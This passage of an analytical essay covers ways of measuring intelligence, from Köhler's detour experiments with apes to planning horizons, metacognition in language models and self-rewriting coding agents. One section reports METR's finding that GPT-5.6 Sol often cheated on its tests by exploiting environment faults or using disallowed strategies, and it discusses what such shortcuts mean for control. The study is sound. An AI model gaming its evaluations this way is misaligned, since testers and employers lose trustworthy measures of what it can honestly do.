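The beginner and the card player could even be the same network. Suppose it starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits. Pretraining on other card games brings it to 700, but counts as 800 bits of experience because it involves repetition. Practising the new game then supplies the last 300. If the measurement starts before pretraining, the network has priors of 0.1 and experience of 1.1. If it starts afterwards, the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. If the best practice program stays the same, the network scores 0.42 in the first case and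 0.10 in the second, although its history is the same and it plays equally well.

The 0.42 score describes the network together with the method that trained it, which is useful for comparing training methods. The 0.10 score describes the pretrained network and is more relevant to teaching it a new game. The same choice arises with people. Chollet starts at birth and treats what evolution has put into our genes as priors. He expects these priors to be limited, because evolution passes on information very slowly and mostly about things that stay the same for a long time.

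Chen's complaint about unlimited data and computing power doesn't apply to data, since the formula counts experience, but it does apply to computing power. Suppose two programs learn a game from the same ten examples, but one takes a minute and the other takes a year because it tests every program it can write. If their priors are also the same, they get the same score. Chollet acknowledges that one could add computing, time, energy and risk to the formula, but thinks information is the most useful quantity to focus on for now.

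Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many abilities that make up human intelligence. Chollet answers that his definition also includes memory and the ability to reason about new problems, because a system uses them to learn. Gurevich doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

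### Learning with fixed weights

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers usually keep the weights fixed once the model is in use, but the model can still learn from its context, the text it is currently processing. For example, if a user writes a few sentences in an invented language with their translations, the model may be able to translate the next one.

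Chollet's formula can describe this in two ways. The fixed network looks like one of his skill programs, which he describes as frozen versions of what a system can do, though they may have a working memory and adapt to new situations within their task. On this description, what the model does with the invented language is part of its existing skill, and the intelligence belongs to the process that trained it.

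One can also treat the model and its context together as the intelligent system. Chollet requires such a system to have a state that changes in response to new data, but that state doesn't have to be the weights. Here the context is the state that changes, the weights supply the priors, and the example sentences are the experience. This seems to be the better description of a model that faces an unfamiliar task. Chollet says that when a system adapts during a real test, the test belongs in the training phase of his formula.

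Wang's definition gives a more mixed result. During a conversation, a model can meet his conditions fairly well, since it has limited room for text, users expect a prompt reply, and they can ask about anything. But Wang also expects an adaptive system never to return to an earlier state. A model that starts each conversation with an empty context returns to the same state every time, so it adapts within a conversation but its ability stays fixed from one conversation to the next. Software that saves notes and puts them into later contexts would change this, although the weights would stay the same.

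A tester can measure learning in context by counting the examples a model needs to reach a threshold. Suppose one model correctly translates 10% of sentences in an invented language with no examples and 90% after twenty, while another translates 60% with no examples and 90% after five. The second model looks like the faster learner, but its 60% score with no examples suggests that the language resembles something in its training data.

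However, a low score without examples doesn't prove that the task is new to a model. The model may already contain the right rule but need examples to select it. If it contains 1,024 equally likely rules, the examples need to supply only 10 bits to identify the right one. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write out, the model's priors are 0.99, and Chollet's formula gives it a score of at most about 0.01. A model that had to work out most of the 1,000 bits from the examples could score far higher, even if both models gave the same answers at the end. To tell them apart, the tester has to invent rules that are unlikely to be in the training data and check that the model can't easily build them from rules that are.

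## Foresight and the ability to get round obstacles

A system that has learned a task may still fail at it when something gets in the way. Suppose two commuters find their usual road to work flooded. One waits for the water to go down, while the other turns round and takes a different road. Turning round requires foresight as well as persistence, because it means driving away from work for a while. A driver who judged each turn only by whether it led closer to work would never do it.

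The psychologist William James treated the ability to get round obstacles as a sign of mind. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. But if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. Chis-Ciure and Levin base their definition of intelligence on this idea, which they quote as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

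But an agent can vary its means without foresight. James also describes a frog under water with an upturned jar over it. The frog swims up, hits the glass and explores until it comes out under the rim. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs often escaped this way even without their cerebral hemispheres. A test of foresight therefore has to distinguish finding a way round by chance from seeing one beforehand.

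### Detours in apes, hens and children

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, tried to make this distinction with nine chimpanzees on Tenerife, mostly in 1914. In each experiment he blocked the direct way to some fruit, left a roundabout way open, and made sure the animal could take in the whole situation. He criticised Edward Thorndike's earlier experiments, in which cats and dogs had to get out of cages by working a mechanism they could only partly see. An animal that can't see how a mechanism works has to rely on luck, so its failure shows little about its foresight.

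Köhler compared the apes with a dog, some hens and a girl of fifteen months. He put the dog in a dead end and dropped food on the far side of the railing. It hesitated, turned round and ran to the food in one smooth curve, but it got stuck when the food landed directly in front of its nose. The girl pushed at the barrier, looked about, laughed and trotted round it. The hens rushed back and forth along the wire. Some ran round the end once they happened to reach a point where the rest of the way was short, but none managed a detour that first led away from the food.

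Köhler credited an animal with insight if a complete solution that suited the whole layout appeared at once. Typically the animal paused and then moved without a break, whereas a lucky success consisted of separate movements in different directions. This criterion depends on the observer's judgement, and a well-practised trick can look just as smooth. Köhler partly addressed this by varying the situation. When he changed where a swinging basket of fruit came within reach, the chimpanzees climbed to the new place rather than the old one.

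Köhler's chimpanzees could also plan a route they couldn't see. While a chimpanzee called Sultan watched, Köhler threw a banana out of a high window and closed the shutter. Sultan ran through a door, along a corridor and out of another door, and began searching under the window.

One experiment came close to giving a scale of difficulty. A banana lay outside the bars in a shallow tray with one side missing. The ape had a stick but couldn't lift the fruit over the edge with it easily, so the best solution was to push the fruit out through the open side and then pull it round. If the open side faced away from the ape, the fruit had to start by moving directly away. Köhler made the task easier by turning the tray so that the fruit could leave at an angle or straight to the side. Eight chimpanzees tried it, but he ranked only seven, because the other one's arms were too weak to control the stick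 well:

| Chimpanzee | Hardest position solved | Help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nueva | open side facing away | none |
| Sultan | open side facing away | the fruit first bounced towards the opening by accident |
| Chica, Grande | open side facing away | practice with the tray turned |
| Tercera | tray partly turned | an accidental bounce |
| Tschego, Rana | open side to the left or right | none, but both kept starting in the wrong direction |

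While writing up the results, Köhler noticed that this ranking matched his earlier ranking of the animals' intelligence. That is only weak support for the test, since he made both rankings himself.

The chimpanzees had no trouble walking round an obstacle of the same shape as the tray. A two-year-old boy who failed the task with the stick and tray could also walk round obstacles easily. Foresight in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to foresight in another, even if the geometry is the same. Köhler thought the tray might be harder because the animal had to use a tool, or because it had to imagine the detour from the fruit's position instead of its own.

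Köhler also tried adding more stages. In one test, the fruit was outside the bars, a stick was up by the roof, and Sultan needed a box to climb on to reach the stick. The box was full of stones and almost too heavy to move. Sultan took out a stone, carried it under the stick, and then tried to push the stone through the bars as if it were a stick. Eventually he took out another stone, dragged the box under the stick, climbed up for the stick and got the fruit. Köhler concluded that further stages would teach him little, because he could no longer tell a plan with mistakes in it from trial and error.

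### Trial and error before acting

In *The Nature of General Intelligence and Ability* (1924), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone argues that planning is itself a form of trial and error, and that what matters is how early an agent rejects its bad ideas. He distinguishes four grades of conduct, from least to most intelligent.

At the lowest grade, people make their mistakes in action, such as stepping into a puddle before learning that it is wet. At the perceptual grade, they see the puddle and step round it. At the ideational grade, they remember that workmen are repaving a street and choose another route before the street is in sight. Someone limited to perception would have to reach the "street closed" sign before changing route. At the highest grade, people choose among concepts that don't yet include any particular route. Thurstone's example is a visitor who gets off a train with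 only the idea of finding a convention's headquarters.

A tester can't watch someone reject an idea, but can often see where they change course. If the closed section is 300 metres down the street, a walker who turns back at the sign walks 600 metres further than one who remembers the roadworks. However, rejecting an option early helps only if it is the right decision. A walker who avoids the street because of roadworks that ended last week has done the trial and error in thought and still takes longer. Thurstone allows for this by requiring the trial and error to be effective, but he gives no unit that combines how early people reject options with how often they are right to do so.

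He also doubted that mechanical manipulation tasks tested intelligence unless they demanded more and more abstraction. The tray experiment suggests such tasks can still test foresight well. All seven apes he ranked could push a banana with a stick, but they differed in whether they saw that it had to go the wrong way first.

### Obstacles and horizons in a problem space

Chis-Ciure and Levin use a formalism that can describe all of these tasks. They extend the idea of a problem space, which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed to study human problem-solving. It has five parts:

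| Part | Meaning | Example: a robot leaving a building |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | the situations the agent can be in, including the start and the goal | its position |
| Operators (O) | the moves it can make, each with a cost | taking one step |
| Constraints (C) | moves that are physically impossible in a given state | walking through a wall |
| Evaluation (E) | how good each state is for the agent | how close it is to the exit |
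| Horizon (H) | how many steps ahead the agent considers | up to nine steps, for example |

Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal despite obstacles, which are constraints the agent doesn't know about until they come within its horizon. They measure the degree of intelligence by search efficiency, K, which is the number of powers of ten by which the agent's search is more efficient than blind search.

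Suppose the exit is five steps to the robot's right along a corridor, but the door at the third step is locked. The only way round takes nine steps: one left, one up to a parallel corridor, six right and one down. Rooms open off both corridors, and a robot that moved at random would need 400 steps on average to get out.

The robot has a map but can't tell that the door is locked until it gets there. It takes two steps to the door, two steps back and nine steps round, or 13 in all. Its K is log₁₀(400/13), which is about 1.5. With a warning light visible from the start, it would need only nine steps and its K would be 1.65. A robot that kept pushing at the door, as the filings press against the card, would never get out, however many steps it took.

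The example also shows how far ahead a robot must look to find a detour. Suppose a simpler robot always considers the points it can reach within its horizon and heads for the one closest to the exit, measuring distance as if there were no walls. At the locked door it is three steps from the exit. The detour first takes it to a point seven steps from the exit, and it reaches a point closer to the exit than the door only after nine moves. A robot that looks eight steps ahead will therefore stay at the door forever. If it had known about the locked door from the start, when it was five steps from the exit, a horizon of seven would have been enough. Being closer to the goal can make a detour harder to find, as it did for the dog with food in front of its nose, although Köhler suspected that the smell also held its attention.

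Chis-Ciure and Levin use the horizon for both how far ahead an agent plans and how far away it notices obstacles, but these are different abilities. The robot with the map can plan a nine-step route but notices a locked door only when it gets there. Sultan planned a way to the banana through places he couldn't see. A measure of foresight would need a separate number for each ability.

Estimating the horizon is also difficult. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba a horizon of about one step, where a step is the time a chemical signal takes to spread across the cell, about a third of a second. They give the flatworm a horizon of about 22,000 steps, based on a phase of about six hours in the division of its stem cells and a time step of one second. They call such figures educated guesses. With steps of one minute, the flatworm's horizon would be only 360. A long delay also doesn't show that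 an agent plans that far ahead, since a kitchen timer can run for six hours without planning.

### The price of looking ahead

If an agent has three options at every step, looking one step ahead means comparing three possibilities. Each additional step triples the number, so looking ten steps ahead means comparing 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Newell and Simon, quoted by Chis-Ciure and Levin, thought the task of intelligence was to avert this "exponential explosion of search".

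K leaves out all this planning if the tester counts only physical steps. Suppose the robot with the map considers all 59,049 sequences once before setting out, and considering each one uses a thousandth as much energy as a step. Planning then uses as much energy as 59 steps, which raises the total from 13 to 72 and lowers K from 1.5 to 0.7. The robot is still more efficient than one that moves at random, but it uses most of its energy on planning.

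A planner can avoid most of this work by rejecting options early, as Thurstone suggested. If the robot remembers that one of its three first moves leads to a dead end, it can skip the 19,683 sequences that begin with that move.

Dividing the journey also helps. If the robot picks a halfway point and plans five steps to it and five from it, it has to consider only 243 sequences for each half, or 486 in total. But this works only if the halfway point is a good one. A young chimpanzee called Koko needed a box to reach a stick, and the stick to reach some fruit. He dragged the box to the fruit and left it there while he stretched in vain for the stick. When Köhler came back after a few minutes away, Koko had moved the box under the stick and got the fruit.

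### Keeping options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a theory of intelligence that doesn't require a particular goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the theory describes a force that moves a system towards states with a greater choice of future paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure this choice by causal path entropy, the entropy of the paths a system might take from its present state over a given period. If all the paths are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so eight possible paths give an entropy of 3 bits and a single path gives zero.

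In one of their examples, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole hinged to it. An upright pole has more possible futures than a fallen one because it can still go either way, so the force keeps it upright, although nobody has given the cart that goal. The force could also draw the robot away from the locked door, since a dead end usually has fewer continuations than a junction. The robot wouldn't need to look nine steps ahead to find a reason to leave the dead end. But once out, it would have no particular reason to go to the exit.

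The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) objected in *Comment* that under some conditions there is no force. Kappen considers a system that moves in separate time steps and whose random fluctuations are equally strong everywhere. For example, a walker who steps left or right at random on an endless line has 1,024 equally likely paths over the next ten steps, or 10 bits of entropy. This is true wherever the walker starts, so no position has more options than any other. A wall could change this by removing some of the paths. Kappen also notes that one might get a force by comparing the paths with those of a reference process, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify everything this requires.

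The physicist Enrique Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says he published the main relations about ten years earlier in a simpler model, and calls the claim about maximizing the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Who published first doesn't affect whether the definition is a good one, but Kappen's objection does, because it leaves the definition incomplete without further details about the system.

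A broader problem is that many possible futures are of no use to anyone. If a machine scatters a box of sand in the wind, the sand has far more possible futures than it did in the box, but the machine hasn't done anything intelligent. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) tries to solve this by requiring the agent to preserve its own existence, meaning that it maintains a boundary between its internal states and the outside world. The paper argues that maximizing entropy produces the goal-directed behaviour of complex animals only under this condition. The condition adds a goal, staying in existence, to a theory that otherwise does without goals.

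*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) presents the principle as a statement about what an observer knows. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider all its future paths equally likely. If one door leads to three of four possible destinations and another leads to the fourth, the observer should expect the agent to choose the first door three times in four. This may be a sensible prediction, but it doesn't show that an agent that behaves this way is intelligent, because the agent may simply be wandering.

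*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* instead treats options as a means to a goal. An agent that wants to win at the board game Othello tries to increase its own available moves and reduce its opponent's. On this view, an intelligent agent should also give up options when doing so serves its goal. When Sultan ate the banana, for example, he gave up the option of eating it later. Turner and colleagues' definition of power fits this view better than path entropy does, because it weighs options by how well they serve a range of possible goals.

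### Why task length is not planning depth

People who test AI systems often measure something else that sounds like foresight. The research nonprofit METR (2026) reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete in half its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and calculates the horizon from how often each model succeeds. A model that succeeds on most one-hour tasks, half of all four-hour tasks and few ten-hour tasks would have a horizon of about four hours.

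METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By mid-2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so METR considers measurements in that range unreliable.

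The hours don't refer to how long the model works, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. They also don't show how far ahead it plans. Copying 480 handwritten forms at a minute each takes a person eight hours but never requires looking beyond the next form. An expert may need only ten minutes to solve a chess problem that depends on seeing ten moves ahead.

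A model's time horizon can grow without its foresight improving. Suppose one mistake ruins the copying job, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets one form in 693 wrong will finish all 480 without a mistake about half the time, so its horizon on such tasks is eight hours. If its error rate halves, its horizon doubles to 16 hours, although it still considers only one form at a time. Noticing and correcting mistakes would have a similar effect.

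Long software projects usually require some planning, so a longer time horizon is some evidence of more foresight. A tester could get more direct evidence by keeping task length fixed and varying how soon a bad early choice causes trouble. In one version, a programmer's poor choice of file format might cause an error at the next step, and in another only after fifty steps. A model that does much worse in the delayed version is probably weak at planning, while one that does equally badly in both may just be unreliable.

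### When the obstacle is a rule

The locked door and the flooded road are physical obstacles. An agent may also meet a rule, which it can break but isn't supposed to. In June 2026, the difference between these two kinds of obstacle prevented METR from giving a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as improving its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and calls during a test. The time horizon depended heavily on how these attempts counted:

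| How cheating attempts count | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

To see how such large differences can arise, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 20 succeed honestly, 40 fail honestly and 40 pass by cheating. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 33% (20 out of 60) if the tester discards them, and 60% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon in the first two cases but within it in the last.

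None of these methods shows how often the model could have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks within the rules. Discarding the attempts would be reasonable if they were otherwise typical, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success shows whether the model can get a passing result, which isn't enough for an employer who wants a working program.

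METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review was for confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions.

Yudkowsky's criterion about creative shortcuts seems to favour the highest figure. An observer who infers the model's goal from its behaviour may conclude that the goal was a passing result, which the model achieved by an unexpected route, much like removing the opponent's queen from the chessboard. But if the goal is to complete the task as its author intended, the same attempt fails. Measuring optimization power can't settle which goal to use, because the calculation starts with a ranking of outcomes, and the two goals rank a cheated result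 differently.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's formalism has the same gap, because its constraints cover only physically impossible moves. Suppose the robot's locked door is now a fire door that opens easily but has a sign forbidding its use. A robot that ignores the sign gets out in five steps, and one that obeys it needs nine. Blind search now takes only 150 steps on average, because random movement sometimes leads through the fire door. Which robot appears more intelligent depends on whether the tester counts the sign as an obstacle. If the sign doesn't count, K is 1.48 for the robot that ignores it and 1.22 for the one that obeys. If it counts as a wall, blind search takes 400 steps again, the obedient robot scores 1.65, and the other robot's route is not a solution.

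Whether a workaround counts as cheating also depends on intention. When the side of the tray got in Nueva's way, she pushed the whole tray aside with her stick. Nobody would call this cheating, because nobody could have told her not to. An AI model can read its instructions, so it can break a rule knowingly. But instructions can be unclear, and METR thinks their exact wording and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who wants to measure obedience should first check that the model understands the rule.

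The choice of score also depends on the question being asked. A company deciding whether to give a model a week of programming work needs to know what the model will do within the rules. Someone worried about a model escaping control should take its shortcuts seriously, because a system that ignores its instructions in a test may ignore them elsewhere. But success through a flaw in a test doesn't mean similar flaws exist outside it.

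Testers can also remove the shortcut. Köhler had to watch carefully to stop his chimpanzees from reaching hanging fruit by climbing along the roof, a route he hadn't meant to test. Fixing the faults in a test environment likewise turns a rule into a physical obstacle and gives a clearer measure of whether a model can find another way. However, the test then no longer shows whether the model would obey the rule if it could break it.

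## Meta-level functioning, or choosing and improving one's own methods

A system functions at the meta-level when it chooses, monitors or changes its own methods instead of working on the task itself. For example, a commuter who finds the road flooded and needs another route makes a meta-level decision about how long to study the map before picking one. The term covers at least four abilities, and a system may have some of them without the others.

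| Ability | A test that one could run |
|---|---|
| Deciding how long to think, and by which method | Set a timed exam where extra thought helps on only some questions, and compare the marks with what the best division of the time would have earned |
| Knowing what one does not know | Ask the system whether it can answer each question, then see whether it does |
| Learning how to learn | Teach it a series of unrelated skills and see whether the later ones take less practice |
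| Changing one's own program | Let it rewrite its own code, then compare the old and new versions on tasks that neither has met |

### When to stop thinking

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits. On their approach, a computation is worth as much as it can be expected to improve the agent's choice:

value of a computation = expected worth of the choice after it − expected worth of the best choice before it

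Suppose the best action an agent has found is worth 10, and a further calculation has a one-in-five chance of revealing one worth 18. Otherwise the agent will still take the action worth 10, so the calculation raises the expected worth of its choice by 1.6, to 11.6. The agent should do the calculation if it uses resources worth 1, but not if it uses resources worth 2.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those whose benefit doesn't justify the time they take, and those that can't change what the agent does. If the agent's favourite action appears to be worth 10, a calculation that could only reveal an alternative worth 9 is worth nothing, because the agent would choose the favourite anyway. But checking whether the favourite is worse than it appears can be worthwhile. If the second choice is worth 8,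 and a check has a one-in-five chance of showing that the favourite is really worth 3, the check is worth 1, a fifth of the 5 the agent would gain by switching.

Two computations can also be worthless separately and valuable together. Suppose an agent already has an action worth 10, and a new action is worth 18 if it passes two independent checks, each with even odds, and nothing if it fails either. Passing one check raises the new action's expected worth only to 9, so an agent that values one check at a time will never start. But the new action passes both checks one time in four, and the agent then gains 8, so the pair of checks is worth 2. Choosing computations perfectly requires considering such combinations, which *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) calls "computationally intractable". The paper proposes an algorithm that learns to estimate a value between that of the next step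 alone, which is 0 here, and that of perfect information, which is 2.

### The cost of deciding how to decide

Working out that the calculation is worth 1.6 takes time too. If making the estimate reduces the agent's payoff by 0.8 and doing the calculation reduces it by 1, the agent ends up 0.2 worse off than if it had just taken the 10. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that also takes time, as does deciding whether to work that out, and so on without end.

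Russell's answer to this regress is bounded optimality, a standard for whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environments.

Suppose half of an agent's decisions are like the original example, and in the other half calculation never helps. Each calculation subtracts 1 from the agent's gain. A program that never calculates gains nothing, and one that always calculates loses 0.2 per decision on average. A third program first runs a quick check, which subtracts 0.2 and shows which kind of decision it faces, and then calculates only when that helps. It gains 0.1 on average, so it is the best of the three. If the check subtracted 0.4 instead, this program would lose 0.1 on average, and the agent would do better never to calculate.

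The designer does the work of comparing the programs once, before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't have to decide how to decide. Evolution or training can also do this work. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for one class of designs. They also define a weaker, asymptotic version of bounded optimality that may be easier to achieve. They suggest that AI could be described as the study of bounded optimality, though they add that this claim may not last.

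Bounded optimality is less useful as a measure of intelligence. A thermostat's program may well be the best one for its chip and its job, so bounded optimality measures how well a program uses its machine rather than how much the program can do. The result also depends on which environments the tester includes, as with universal intelligence.

### Whether models know what they know

A quick look at a problem helps only if it lets the agent predict how well it would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two aspects of this ability. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Sensitivity means that a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

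A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 40 mistakes. Another model also gets 60 right, and reports 99% confidence on those and 90% on the rest. Although it is poorly calibrated, a user who discards every answer below 95% will remove exactly the 40 mistakes.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard measure for each property. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. AUC, the measure of sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.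 It is 0.5 for the first model, which is no better than chance, and 1 for the second.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared their replies with how they did. If models know their own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. This relationship was very weak, averaging 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

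The models mostly agreed on which factual questions looked hard, but differed in how readily they answered yes. For general knowledge, their shared judgment of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for them. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models.

On another set of mathematics problems, which seemed to be an exception with an average of 0.072, the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the self-knowledge they were looking for, which requires assessing an ability without using it. The answer may still help someone decide whether to trust the model, but it comes too late to help the model decide whether the problem is worth attempting.

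The models' reasoning contained information about their chances of success that they didn't use in their replies. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier from surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as how often "maybe" and "wait" appeared. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the model's own repeated yes-or-no judgements. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's judgements had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the classifier's was 0.79.

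The experiment has some weaknesses. In the comparison of the 20 models, each gave only one yes or no per question, which hides how sure it was. Removing supporting passages from some questions may also have made them ambiguous. And the standard is strict, because a model with only a general sense of which questions are hard can still give its user a useful warning.

One explanation for overconfidence is that training often rewards only correct answers, so a guess might be rewarded but "I don't know" is not. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, directly trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On questions from other fields, it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. A model that would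 name the same wrong capital city 19 times out of 20 would therefore be confident in that answer.

Tests should therefore include fields that the confidence training didn't cover, and should score self-knowledge separately from knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) separates the two scores on its 453 questions by scoring a model's confidence in its answer regardless of whether the answer is right. A weak model can then outscore a stronger one if its confidence better matches its ability.

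### Finding a way to search

Learning how to learn means improving the methods one uses on new problems. Yudkowsky offers a way to think about this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he applies his measure of optimization one level up, to how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches a given space.

Someone could attempt Toby's task of printing ten million identical bits by testing programs, starting with the shortest, instead of random strings. If a 20-bit program solves the problem, the search takes at most 21 bits instead of the apparent ten million, because there are only about 2.1 million programs of 20 bits or fewer. This calculation ignores the time needed to run each program and, like universal intelligence, depends on the programming language.

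Yudkowsky thinks random selection is the only absolute standard for how easy a solution is to find. Any other standard depends on the search method. If solutions improve smoothly in one direction, for example, natural selection moves that way in small steps, while a person searching the same space can use a better method, working out the slope and curvature to jump ahead.

On this view, an agent learns how to learn when experience improves the order in which it tries methods. If the right program moves from two-millionth to thousandth place on the agent's list, the search becomes 2,000 times shorter, a reduction of about 11 bits, each time the agent meets a new problem of that kind.

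A tester who can't see a learner's methods can still measure how much practice the learner needs. Suppose two students learn four games. One needs 100 rounds for each game, while the other needs 100, 70, 50 and 40. The second student seems to have become better at learning, provided the games are equally hard and have little in common. If they are all card games, knowledge of cards could explain the improvement. The tester should also vary the order of the games between students, in case the later ones happen to be easier.

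Some current models struggle even to learn from repeated attempts at one game. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could write down what they had learned, but their play didn't improve even after 30 trials.

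### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change is beneficial by its own measure of utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a change is an improvement from proving that the machine can now solve problems it could not solve before.

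In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice. A new tool for testing code might help one coding agent and confuse another, and nobody can prove beforehand which will happen. Their system instead tests each change on programming benchmarks. It keeps an archive of agents and picks which to modify, favouring those that score well but have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

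After 80 rounds, the best agent had learned to replace individual pieces of text rather than whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, improved on this approach by letting an agent compare its failures on different tasks, or compare its attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. They tested their system against the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their descendants do:

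| System | Model used on the tests | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or o3-mini for Polyglot | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

In all three systems, the model's weights stay fixed and only the harness changes. Some of these improvements also help other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in Zhang and colleagues' original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one.

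The benchmarks make the gains hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is probably in the models' training data. Many of the scores also come from small samples. The Mendel system's lead over Huxley on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they were able to do only a few independent runs.

Choosing the best agent by its score also favours agents that were lucky or that suit those particular tasks. The Darwin system gained 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during its development, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The Huxley agent that had improved so much on Polyglot fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, while the Mendel agent rose to 26.7%.

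Later work uses stronger checks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) treats a whole run of self-modification as one data point, and freezes the resulting agents before testing them on other benchmarks. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes agents that predict the effect of a change before spending resources to test it, which is a practical use of the value of computation. On 166 tasks not used in their development, these agents gained a median of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for HyperAgents, an earlier system.

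### Measuring the ability to improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit its own code, but it can't edit the mechanism that turns its past results into instructions for the next change. Adding another program to improve that mechanism would only move the problem up a level, as in the regress of deciding how to decide. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore tried to make the mechanism editable by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into a single program that can edit both.

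They also devised a test of the ability to improve. A change-making agent gets 50 attempts to produce a better task-solving agent, and its score is the gain of the best one over the original. Its own code stays fixed throughout, so it can't improve while the test is running. In the main experiment, agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots had to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics:

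| What comes from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the task-solving agent | 0.10 |
| Only the change-making agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the agent that makes the changes. It had acquired general habits, such as recording scores and noting what had worked, that were useful in a field new to it. This is good evidence of learning how to improve, though the size of the gain is misleading. The original grader scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

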